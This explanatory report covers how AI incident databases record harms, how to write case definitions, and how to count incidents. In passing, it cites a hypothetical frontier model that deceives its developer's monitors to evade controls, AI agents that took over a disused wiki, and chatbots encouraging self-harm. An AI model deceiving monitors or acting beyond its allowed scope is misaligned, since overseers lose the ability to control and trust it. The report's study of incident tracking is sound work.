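# Classifying AI incidents and rating their severity from few cases

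## What AI incident databases record

An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system harmed someone or came close to it. Entries include robotaxi collisions, wrongful arrests after a false face match, scams with cloned voices, and court filings that cite cases a chatbot made up. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long kept comparable records, which helped make them safer. Most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from the press. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that as of May 2026 only the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York had laws requiring AI-specific incident reports. None of these laws requires anyone to publish the reports.

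A report is one published or submitted account of an event, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident is the event itself, one that implicates an AI system in harm, and it can have many reports. Anyone who wants to learn from the collected incidents has to decide whether each one belongs in the collection as a case, how severe it was, and what it suggests about the underlying risk, meaning harm that hasn't happened yet or that nobody recorded.

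### Who runs the databases and how they fill them

The Responsible AI Collaborative is the steward of the AI Incident Database (AIID), according to the database's *Contact and Follow* page. The AIID relies mainly on members of the public, who send in material, and human editors, who decide what to do with it. The material is mostly news articles but also includes court filings, academic papers and social media posts. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named people. Most of these contributors submit whatever they happen to read, though some run keyword alerts or search the foreign press with translation software.

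The AI Incident Database (AIID) held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared. In September 2026, the newest entries on its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page were incident 1697 and report 7977. These serial numbers give only an approximate size because editors retire some of them when they merge duplicates. The editors do not establish what happened in each case. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes the contents as "publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm".

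The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository has a wider scope. AIAAIC describes it as an independent, open, public interest initiative. Anyone can submit a report through the form *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and AIAAIC reviews each submission against the criteria in its user guide. People can use the form to report controversies over secretive systems as well as demonstrable harm, so a public backlash against an opaque algorithm can qualify.

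The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is almost entirely automated. It is run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same happening into an "event", and passes on the events related to AI. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models then process these events. A small model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models also label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label, so an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards. Another model then uses three articles to write the title and summary and fill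 in the country, type of harm and severity. At the end of September 2026, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,000 incidents and hazards. Some six weeks later it listed about 18,900, an increase of more than twenty entries a day.

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) classifies incidents from the AIID and collects none of its own. Outside groups have contributed several classification schemes to the AIID, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents and uses a language model to label each one by type of risk, cause and severity of harm (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *AI Incident Tracker*). Its staff have spot-checked the labels but have not finished a systematic validation, so they ask readers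 to treat any trend as indicative.

Agreement between these collections is weaker confirmation than it looks, because all three entries for an incident may trace back to one journalist. The tracker repeats the AIID's entries by design, and Mengesha and colleagues judge that the AIID and AIM probably draw on much the same news sources.

### From an event to a severity label

An Australian woman agreed to let an AI scribe, software that transcribes medical conversations, transcribe her first appointment with a urologist. The software falsely wrote in her medical record that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported the story in August 2026, and about five weeks later it appeared on the AI Incident Database home page as incident 1695.

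Several people had to make a judgement before that could happen. Somebody had to notice the sentence, recognise it as false, and blame the software rather than the doctor's typing. The patient might not have noticed a less striking mistake, such as a slightly wrong date for an old operation. A journalist then had to decide that readers would care, and it presumably helped that the sentence was an accusation of illegal drug use and that the patient was willing to speak on the record. After publication, someone connected with the database had to come across the article and think it worth entering.

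The editor then applies the tests. Atherton and McGregor ask whether there is a specific event, whether an AI system is identifiable, whether that system helped to produce the harm, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether at least one source supports the essential facts. In the scribe case, the event and the system are easy to identify. To test causation, the editor makes a rough judgment about whether much the same harm would probably have occurred without the AI. Here it would not have, because a urologist working from her own notes is very unlikely to have invented the mushrooms.

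Harm is harder to judge. The guide excludes "ordinary friction" and normally treats a chatbot's wrong answer as a product error if no one relied on it. Here the error had entered a medical record, and the ABC's headline described the patient as devastated. An editor evidently considered that enough, though a stricter editor could have asked whether any doctor acted on the false entry.

The editor also has to check that the event is not already in the database under another title, and to choose a date. Under the guide, the editor should use the day of the event, and the article's publication date only as a last resort. Wording the entry also takes judgement. The title of incident 1695 includes "reportedly" because the editors have a published account but no finding by a court or regulator.

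Severity is rated last, and the AIID's editors do not normally rate it when they make an entry. When an entry reaches the tracker, a language model rates its severity on an ordered scale for each of ten types of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers did the same task by hand on ten incidents, using only the raw reports, and reached no more than "fair" agreement on severity. A rating based only on reports depends on what the journalist thought to ask. If the ABC's reporter never asked whether the false entry had changed the patient's treatment, neither a person nor a model has any basis for rating physical harm.

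### Near misses, hazards and risk

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, by chance or because someone acted in time. AIID editors accept near misses as incidents, under the name "near harm", if something outside the system prevented the damage. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down usually does not count, because its safeguard worked as intended.

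A hazard is a circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A laboratory demonstration that attackers could hijack a certain kind of chatbot is a hazard until someone does it to a real user. The AIID files hazards separately as "issues", whereas AIM lists them alongside incidents, and its software applies the label broadly. In late September 2026, the hazards on the OECD site included a consultancy's estimate that 11 million American workers may have to change occupation by 2035 and a warning to investors in the prospectus of the AI company Anthropic. In the snapshot that Mengesha and colleagues took earlier in the year, 5,312 of AIM's 14,530 entries were hazards. Quoting the full total as the number of "AI incidents" therefore overstates the number of incidents by more than half.

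Severity is how bad the harm from an event was, or could have been, regardless of how often such events happen. Risk combines severity with likelihood, so the most severe incident in a database may not come from the riskiest system. A fatal crash is severe even if the manufacturer's vehicles could drive another hundred million miles without a second one. An AI scribe that introduces a small error into one record in fifty may do more total harm than that crash when it is used across a national health service.

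Estimating risk from incidents also requires knowing the exposure, which is how much opportunity there was for harm, such as miles driven, conversations held or appointments transcribed. Public databases rarely include it. Mengesha and colleagues note that for most kinds of AI harm, nobody outside the companies knows how many people use a system or how many decisions it makes.

### Three things mixed in one count

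Suppose that the number of AI scribe incidents in a database doubles from one year to the next. Scribes may have become more error-prone. Doctors may simply be using them more, or journalists may have become interested in the subject. The count alone cannot separate these explanations, because it is roughly a product of three quantities:

recorded incidents ≈ exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting probability

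The last term is the chance that an incident reaches the database. In an invented example, doctors use AI scribes in one million appointments a year, one appointment in 10,000 leads to a harmful false entry, and one such entry in twenty reaches the database. That makes 100 harmful entries a year, five of which are recorded as incidents. Doubling the number of appointments, the error rate or the reporting rate would raise the five to ten. So would four times as many appointments with half the error rate, even though each appointment would be safer.

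All three quantities change in practice. Exposure can grow quickly. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues gathered. If the number of recorded chatbot incidents had stayed flat over those two years, recorded incidents per user would have fallen steeply.

The probability that an incident is reported is harder to observe. Mengesha and colleagues describe reporting as a series of filters. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and make a record of it. The record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up that report, and the event must fall within the database's scope. If half of all incidents passed each of these six filters, one in 64 would reach the database. The chance of passing also depends heavily on the kind of harm. A chatbot that shocks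 English-speaking users and goes viral is likely to be recorded, while a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country with little English-language press may never appear, however many people it affects.

The number of incidents recorded also depends on how editors search for them. Between May and July 2026 the AIID gained 148 incidents, at least fifteen of which concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of manipulated election videos led him to search the local press and then work backwards in time. He warns readers against taking the cluster as a measure of how often harm occurs there. Entry dates can also be misleading. In September 2026 the database gained an incident about a Kansas police lieutenant who used licence-plate readers to track his estranged wife, which a local television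 station had covered in October 2022. Counting incidents by month of entry would place this one nearly four years late.

The OECD site calls AIM an "automated media discourse monitor", and OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* analyses the entries as shifts in press coverage, which is a safe use of the data. Treating the same data as a trend in harm requires assumptions about the other two quantities.

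### Thousands of entries, few for any one question

One database holds well over a thousand incidents, and another holds almost 19,000 entries. But practical questions concern a particular harm from a particular kind of system in a particular period, and few entries, often none, match all three.

Mengesha and colleagues had this problem with a subject that had been in the news for two years. They looked for conversations in which a user in the United States sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. They used a language model to search the AIID and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Only six of the twelve described individual people. Three were about safety tests in which researchers had provoked the bad replies themselves, and three were general accounts, such as a warning from a psychologists'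 association. AIM had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general accounts, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Narrowing the question further, to one company's product or to users under eighteen, would leave some years with no cases.

The harm can be common even when a database has few entries for it. The same researchers estimate from company usage figures that such conversations ran into the millions each year. With so few entries, one extra news story can double a year's count, and a rise from two entries to twelve may reflect a change in news coverage as much as a change in the harm itself.

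Entries also rest on little evidence. One adequate source is enough for an entry. The AIID's serial numbers imply an average of between four and five reports per incident, and some of those are rewrites of another outlet's story. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adds that public databases usually lack the material an investigator would want most, such as the user's instructions, the system's logs and the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they act. In the scribe's case, incident 1695, the audio of the appointment could show whether the software misheard a phrase or invented one, but readers of the entry have only a news story.

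## Writing a case definition

Another editor could have rejected incident 1695, in which an AI scribe wrote a false note about psychedelic mushrooms. Doctors disagree in the same way about whether a feverish patient counts as a case of a disease. Epidemiologists settle such disagreements in advance with a case definition, a fixed set of criteria for deciding whether an event counts as a case. This still takes judgement, but they exercise most of it once, when they write the definition, before they start counting.

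### Condition, person, place and time

A case definition begins with the condition. *Lesson 6*, a training text on outbreaks from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), recommends describing it by simple, objective signs, such as "three or more loose bowel movements per day" rather than "diarrhoea". The investigator then limits the definition by person, place and time. One example in CDC's *Outbreak and Case Definitions* covers students at a particular high school whose fever and cough began between 4 and 24 January 2023. A school nurse could apply that definition without knowing what caused the illness.

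Because diagnoses are often uncertain, investigators also sort cases by the strength of the evidence. For meningococcal disease, a bacterial infection, the Pan American Health Organization uses three levels. In a suspected case, the patient has a sudden fever and at least one other sign, such as a stiff neck or a certain kind of rash. The case becomes probable if the patient's spinal fluid is cloudy, or if the patient had a link to a confirmed case during an epidemic. Only a laboratory test can confirm it. Some probable cases are never confirmed because the doctor saw no need for an expensive test.

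How broad the definition should be depends on the stage of the work. Early in an outbreak, investigators often include confirmed, probable and possible cases because they want to see how far the problem extends, and recording a few extra patients is easier than travelling back to a hospital for those they left out. Later, when they test a particular explanation, they drop the possible cases and sometimes the probable ones, since including people who never had the disease can make the results misleading.

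When a disease is new, the order can be reversed, with a narrow definition first and a broader one later. The first definitions of AIDS and SARS were narrow, so that doctors could learn what the illness looked like from cases they were sure of. Investigators could widen the definitions once they had a laboratory test. New kinds of AI harm are probably closer to AIDS in this respect than to food poisoning on a cruise ship, because nobody yet knows what a typical case looks like.

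Revising a case definition can change which cases qualify without changing how many do. In 1989 health officials encountered a new syndrome of severe muscle pain and raised levels of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Their first definition required at least 2,000 of these cells per cubic millimetre and no other known cause. The revised definition lowered the threshold to 1,000 but also required muscle pain bad enough to disrupt daily life. In a CDC training exercise, trainees apply both definitions to seven patients. Four patients meet each definition, but the revised one excludes a patient with milder pain and adds one with 1,670 cells.

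The definition must also leave out the cause under investigation. If investigators suspect that working in the west wing of a building made people ill, they define a case as illness in anyone who worked in the building, then compare the wings. Editors who want to learn whether one company's AI scribe makes more false entries than another's must likewise define a false entry without naming either product.

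### Levels of certainty when evidence is thin

An AI incident entry is more like a vaccine safety report than a hospital file. Someone submits a vaccine safety report after the event, often with few details, and the person who classifies it never meets the patient. The Brighton Collaboration, a network of vaccine safety specialists, writes case definitions for this situation. Its *Case Definitions* page listed 77 items in 2026, including supporting charts.

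*Anaphylaxis* (Gold, Amarasinghe and colleagues, 2022), for example, revises an older case definition of this severe allergic reaction and sets out five levels. The first three require symptoms that progress rapidly, within an hour of the first sign.

- Level 1 requires a major skin sign, such as hives away from the injection site, and a major sign in another body system, such as measured low blood pressure.
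- Level 2 requires major signs in at least two systems other than the skin.
- Level 3 requires one major sign and a minor one from a different system.
- Level 4 means that the report has too little information to reach any of these levels.
- Level 5 means that the report has enough information and the event is not a case.

Many collections sort reports only into accepted and rejected, so a report of a real harm that lacks detail is rejected along with a well-documented false alarm. If an editor marks the report that lacks detail as level 4 instead, they know to go back and ask for more information.

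The levels measure certainty, which is separate from both severity and causation. A mild reaction with good records can reach level 1, while a death with poor records may stay at level 4. Gold and colleagues leave out the time between the injection and the first sign because it helps to show whether the vaccine caused the reaction, and they want the diagnosis settled before anyone asks about the cause.

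Much of the revision replaced symptoms that patients felt with signs that others could observe. A feeling of the throat closing no longer counts, because panic after an injection can also cause it. Wheezing still counts, but only if a health professional documented it.

The number of cases counted can change greatly depending on who reviews them and how the definition is worded. Gold and colleagues describe 31 reports after COVID-19 vaccination that CDC reviewers had accepted as anaphylaxis under the older Brighton definition. When allergists reassessed the reports, 20 met that definition, 14 met the World Allergy Organization's criteria, and 7 met those of two American bodies.

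Still, the way investigators looked for cases affected the rate more than the definition they used. A study that actively followed 64,900 vaccinated employees found 216 cases per million doses under the Brighton definition and 140 under the American criteria. CDC's estimate, based on voluntary reports, was between 2.5 and 4.7 per million. The Brighton rate was about 50% higher than the American one, but both were at least thirty times CDC's estimate. A better definition would improve an AI incident database, but the database would still lack incidents that nobody reported.

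### The price of a loose definition

Epidemiologists use three proportions to describe how well a case definition works. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it catches. Specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves out. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged events that are true cases. In its 2001 guidelines for evaluating surveillance systems, the CDC warns that as sensitivity rises, positive predictive value may fall.

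Suppose that editors screen 10,000 reports, of which 100 describe true cases. They could use either of two definitions.

| | Loose definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 98% | 99.9% |
| True cases caught | 90 | 60 |
| True cases missed | 10 | 40 |
| False cases let in | 198 | about 10 |
| Total flagged | 288 | about 70 |
| Positive predictive value | 31% | 86% |

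A definition with 98% specificity wrongly includes 2% of the 9,900 reports that are not cases. That is 198 false cases, more than twice the number of true cases it catches. The strict definition includes only about ten false cases, but it misses 40 of the 100 true ones.

Predictive value also depends on the share of reports that describe true cases. If 1,000 of the 10,000 reports did, the loose definition would catch 900 of them and wrongly flag 180 others, so 83% of the flagged reports would be correct. The same definition therefore has a much higher predictive value for reports that volunteers have already selected than for an unfiltered news feed.

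Neither total in the table is close to the true number, 100. An editor who knows the two rates can correct for this, since 288 × 0.31 ÷ 0.90 and 70 × 0.86 ÷ 0.60 both give about 100, but someone first has to measure the rates by checking a sample of both accepted and rejected reports by hand. If the editors switched from the loose definition to the strict one in January, the yearly count would drop from 288 to 70 even if the true number of incidents stayed the same. CDC notes that even a system with low sensitivity can track a trend, as long as its sensitivity stays roughly constant.

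A search for cases can use both definitions. Editors can use the loose one to cut 10,000 reports to 288, then read those 288 closely against the strict one. They lose ten true cases at the first step but avoid reading the other 9,712 reports in full. This approach suits a rare and serious harm, where missing a case is worse than spending an afternoon reading. A claim that one company's product is more dangerous than another's needs the strict definition, because the false cases that the loose one lets in could mostly involve whichever product is in the news.

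### Six definitions side by side

Definitions of an AI incident vary greatly in breadth across incident databases and legislation. Sidhu and colleagues collect the wording used by the AIID, AIAAIC, California and New York. The OECD's definition is in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reproduces the one in the European Union's AI Act.

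| Definition | Harm that qualifies | If no harm occurred |
|---|---|---|
| AIID, "incident" | Alleged harm to people, property or the environment | A near miss counts |
| AIAAIC, "incident" | A sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | Potential harm counts |
| OECD, "incident" | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of human, labour or intellectual property rights | A separate label, "hazard" |
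| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Does not count |
| California SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Death or injury through tampering with a frontier model's weights, stealing them, or losing control of the model; harm from a catastrophic risk | Counts only if the model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk |
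| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California |

A frontier model is one of the largest and most capable general-purpose models, and its weights are the numbers it learned in training. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage. New York's legislators drafted a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, before adopting California's definition.

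The OECD defines its four types of harm broadly. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm under health, damage to a person's reputation under rights, and financial loss under property. They class a near miss as a hazard, while the AIID classes it as an incident, which affects any comparison of the two incident counts.

The EU definition requires harms to health, property and infrastructure to be "serious", but it doesn't require this of breaches of fundamental rights. Read literally, it would cover any breach of an obligation that protects such rights, however small. Perset and Aranda include "serious" in the matching clause of their definition of a serious incident.

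The European Commission put draft guidance on these terms out for comment until 7 November 2025. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists some of the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction, including misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy and downtime. Such events are common, and they become serious incidents only if they lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the listed harms.

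### Who has to report, and from when

An event can meet a legal definition without anyone having a duty to report it. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the duty falls on providers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring and in some medical devices. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report other serious incidents.

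In 2026 the European Union amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which kept the definition of a serious incident but postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, those rules apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 73 was not postponed and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the article defining which systems are high-risk was postponed, so providers probably have to file few Article 73 reports before December 2027.

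Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

California's law is also in force, and New York's takes effect in 2027. In California, a developer has fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

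### Five events under every definition

The next table applies the published wording to five events as if each had happened within every law's jurisdiction, and leaves out who must report. The scribe and the wiki are real cases, the robot is an example from the AIID's guide, and the other two events are invented.

| Event | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
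| An AI scribe adds false drug use to a patient's record | Yes | Probably | Incident | Arguable | No |
| A user dies by suicide after discussing it with a chatbot | Yes | Yes, once public | Serious incident, if the chatbot contributed | Yes, if the chatbot contributed | No |
| A worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously | Yes | Yes, once public | Hazard | No | No |
| AI agents take over a dormant wiki | Arguable | Probably | Arguable | Doubtful | No |
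| A frontier model deceives its developer's monitors during ordinary work; no harm follows | No, unless harm came close | Only if it becomes public | Hazard | No | Yes, if it materially raises catastrophic risk |

No event counts in every column. The suicide is the most severe of the five, but the California and New York definition covers a single death only if it results from loss of control or from someone stealing or tampering with the model's weights. The only event those two states would count is the model that deceived its monitors, which harmed nobody. Their legislators wanted to catch early signs of catastrophe, while the EU's were concerned mainly with harm that has already happened, so a combined total of state and EU reports would be meaningless.

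Whether the scribe's error counts as a serious incident in the EU is arguable, because the definition's clause on fundamental rights doesn't require a breach to be serious. The false entry did no obvious serious harm to the patient's health. But EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and a lawyer could argue that a false medical record breaches an obligation that protects a fundamental right.

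OpenAI had to apply the definition of a serious incident after its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, occupied a disused German wiki in the spring of 2026. It filed a serious incident report, and in September the Commission confirmed receiving it. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the event met the definition. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and chatter on a disused site falls far short of serious harm to property. The Commission has not said which article the report came under.

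Companies usually have a commercial reason to read such a threshold narrowly, because reporting an incident can look like admitting fault. OpenAI had also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, under which reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The code also treats near misses as grounds for reviewing a company's safety framework, although Hennis points out that the AI Act never mentions them.

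If cautious companies report events below the threshold and others argue that real cases fall below it, the number of reports will depend more on how companies interpret the threshold than on how much harm occurs. The Commission may yet clarify the threshold. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

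### A tiered definition for chatbot-associated self-harm

None of these definitions would let two people count the same kind of harm in the same way. Mengesha and colleagues had this problem when they searched for chatbot conversations about suicide and found safety tests and general warnings mixed in with cases involving individual people. The definition below is an untested illustration that borrows its structure from the Brighton Collaboration.

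A case must meet all five criteria.

- **Condition:** a deliberate act of self-injury or self-poisoning, fatal or not, including an attempt that someone interrupted. Suicidal thoughts without an act do not qualify.
- **Conversation:** in the 30 days before the act, the person exchanged messages with a chatbot about their own suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- **Person:** one real individual of any age. The source need not give a name.
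- **Place:** the person was living in the United States.
- **Time:** the act took place in 2026.

The level depends on the evidence for both the act and the conversation. A record of the act is a death certificate, a coroner's finding, or a medical or police file. A record of the conversation is the full chat log from the company, the person's device or a court file. A first-hand account comes from an identified person with direct knowledge, such as a survivor, or a mother who found her son after an overdose and read the messages on his phone.

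| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1, confirmed | Records of both the act and the conversation |
| 2, probable | A record of one and a first-hand account of the other |
| 3, possible | First-hand accounts of both |
| 4, insufficient information | Too little about the act, the conversation or another criterion, and nothing that rules the case out |
| 5, not a case | Enough information to show that at least one criterion fails |

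A lawsuit that includes a death certificate and a father's account of the messages he read on his daughter's phone is a level 2 case. It moves to level 1 if the company hands over the full log and the log confirms his account. A newspaper interview with the same father, with no documents, would be level 3. An article is level 4 if its headline links a chatbot to a teenager's death but its text never describes the conversation. If researchers pose as a thirteen-year-old and obtain dangerous advice, the report is level 5. Their result may still be important, but it belongs in a list of hazards.

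The criteria leave out the chatbot's reply. If a bad reply were part of the definition, every case would contain one, and nobody could use the cases to study whether replies make a difference. Mengesha and colleagues included the reply in their search, which suits a study of bad behaviour. Editors should record separately whether the chatbot encouraged the act, described a method, stayed neutral, argued against it or gave a helpline number.

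The definition includes the conversation with the chatbot, which breaks the epidemiologists' rule about leaving out the suspected cause. This is acceptable for counting and describing cases, but it means they can't be used to find out whether talking to a chatbot makes self-harm more likely. A study of that question would have to start with everyone who harmed themselves, whether or not a chatbot was involved, and compare them with people who did not harm themselves. Level 1 also does not mean that the chatbot contributed to the act, which is a separate judgement.

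The 30-day limit is arbitrary, but without a limit, a single exchange two years earlier would qualify. The Brighton Collaboration similarly had to decide whether to limit how quickly anaphylaxis must progress. In 2007 it set no limit, for fear that an arbitrary one would bias later data. In the revision, Gold and colleagues set a limit of one hour because having no limit could let in too many other conditions. Editors could record the actual number of days so that a later analyst can try a different limit.

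Full logs tend to surface when a family sues, so the cases with better evidence, at level 1, will probably involve more wealthy or determined families and more products from well-known companies. Publishing the number of cases at each level would make this visible. Anyone adopting the definition should test it first. The members of the anaphylaxis group separately classified fifteen reports using a late draft of their definition, then improved the wording where their results were inconsistent.

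### Where the medical model breaks down

In medicine, a "confirmed" case usually has laboratory evidence, but no such test exists for AI harm. A chat log can prove what a chatbot wrote, but not how it affected the person reading it. In the self-harm definition, "confirmed" therefore means only that the case is well documented.

The missing test also makes sensitivity hard to calculate, because someone must know which 100 of the 10,000 reports are true cases. For AI incidents, the best available substitute is a panel of careful reviewers. A sensitivity of 90% would then mean that the definition caught 90% of the cases the panel identified, and the panel could be wrong. Gold and colleagues concluded that anaphylaxis has no "gold standard" definition either. A blood test can support the diagnosis, but hospitals seldom run it and it can miss real cases.

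The term "AI system" is also hard to apply. The Kansas police lieutenant who tracked his estranged wife used licence-plate readers, which rely on image recognition. But the software read the plates correctly, and the abuse lay in searching the records, which any ordinary database allows. An editor could reasonably classify this as an AI incident or as police misconduct that involved a computer. Unlike a virus, which is either in a blood sample or not, software ranges from simple arithmetic to machine learning with no natural dividing line. A narrower term such as "chatbot" is easier to apply, although editors would still have to decide whether it covers voice assistants and talking characters in games.

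Some harms have no agreed signs. Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, that separates tangible harm, which must involve observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. The Brighton approach of preferring observable signs works for tangible harm but works badly for loss of dignity, because the person's own experience is most of that harm.

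Legislators have written criteria for one narrow kind of AI incident. The European Union's amendments prohibit certain AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The image must be realistic, it must show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexual activity, and it must lack that person's explicit consent. Altering an existing picture does not count if it neither exposes more of the body nor changes how explicit the activity is. Two people could apply these criteria independently to the same image and usually agree.

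Nobody has written anything comparable for cases where a shop's face recognition system wrongly identifies a man as a thief in front of his neighbours. An editor can record that the match was false and that staff asked him to leave, but whoever reads the report must still decide whether his humiliation was great enough to count.

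## Deciding what counts as one incident

*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) quotes two news reports of an accident at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. 54 workers needed treatment, and 24 of them went to hospital. The AIID records the accident as one incident. An editor can use a case definition to decide that the accident qualifies, but not whether to enter it once, 24 times or 54 times.

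Every later number depends on what counts as one incident. In an invented example, a faulty update makes one company's AI scribe write the wrong allergy into 200 patients' records, and nobody is hurt. In the same year, three other companies' scribes each make a single error that puts a patient in hospital. If an editor counts each affected patient as an incident, there are 203 incidents, of which 1.5% are severe and 99% come from the first company. Counting each failure instead gives four incidents, of which 75% are severe and 25% come from the first company.

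The 200 wrong allergies are also little evidence of how likely another faulty update is, because one update caused them all. Most formulas for estimating a rate from a few events assume that the events happened independently, so an analyst who counts all 200 as separate events will be far too confident in the estimate.

### Incidents, issues and variants

By late 2022 the AIID had more than 300 incidents and a growing backlog of submissions that raised a real concern but described no particular harm. At least nine of these submissions were about face recognition that Israeli security forces used on Palestinians at checkpoints. The editors were waiting for a known case of mistaken identity before they opened an incident. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed filing such submissions as "issues", the AIID's name for hazards, so that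 the database would still include them.

They also considered the opposite problem. If every mistaken identification at the checkpoints became public, each would qualify as an incident, and the editors would soon have no time for anything else. They therefore introduced a category called a variant, which is an event that involves the same system as a known incident, with the same causes and similar harm. A variant gets a number after a point, so AIID:50.3 would be the third variant of incident 50. A count that excludes variants would include only one incident at the checkpoints, however many people the system had misidentified.

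Editors now follow the rules in the guide by Atherton and McGregor. A new source about a known event becomes another report on the same incident, even if it is a lawsuit or a recall notice. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, that is still one incident. A variant has to match the original incident in system, cause and harm. When the system behind one of the two events is unknown, the guide recommends linking them more loosely as "related" incidents. Editors may also open a separate incident for an event that qualifies as a variant if listing it as one would hide a different place, a different company or its historical importance. Two careful editors could therefore count different numbers of incidents in the same series of similar events.

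A coordinated campaign can have its own entry alongside entries for individual events within it, provided each entry is useful separately. This helps someone looking for a particular fake video, but anyone who adds up the entries will count that video twice. The guide does rule out a separate entry for every post, image or target.

### Harms without clear edges

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes the cases that gave the AIID's editors the most trouble. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended, because many of the children went into foster care. The AIID records the whole affair as incident 101, but an editor could also have opened one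 incident per family. Because each entry has only one date, a chart of incidents by month shows years of harm in a single month.

Other cases involve one product that fails repeatedly. The AIID has separate entries for a Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light and for another whose sudden braking allegedly caused a pile-up in a tunnel. Incident 711, however, is a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. The editors explain that reports about such crashes often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart. A simple count of entries therefore gives the misread moon the same weight as more than a dozen fatal accidents.

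Software can also repeat a mistake without anyone noticing. Google Translate's gender bias is a single entry, although the service could make the same error for anyone who typed a similar sentence. Nobody knows how many people received a biased translation, so an editor could not count them.

Some harms have no identifiable victim. Incident 348 concerns a finding that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. The editors included it because they thought the harm fell on society. Under the 2026 guide, a study that reports a pattern without identifying specific events counts as an issue rather than an incident, so an editor might well classify this one as an issue today.

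### Grouping the records of three databases

The problem grows when researchers combine databases, because each divides events into incidents differently. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of AI harm that later occurred. The researchers combined incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into one list in six steps. They adopted the AIID's principle that one harmful event, or one continuous episode, is one incident, and that any lawsuits and fines that follow are part of it.

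1. **Pool.** They joined records that shared an AIID number or a link to the same article.
2. **Screen.** A language model read the summary of each AIM event that neither of the other databases covered. It kept the event only if harm had occurred and an AI system was part of how it came about. Ordinary malware and IT failures did not qualify.
3. **Cluster.** They gathered records that might describe the same incident, meaning those dated within 45 days of each other with similar titles and summaries. Their measure of similarity gives more weight to rare words that two texts share than to common ones. It runs from 0 to 1, and they set a low bar of 0.2.
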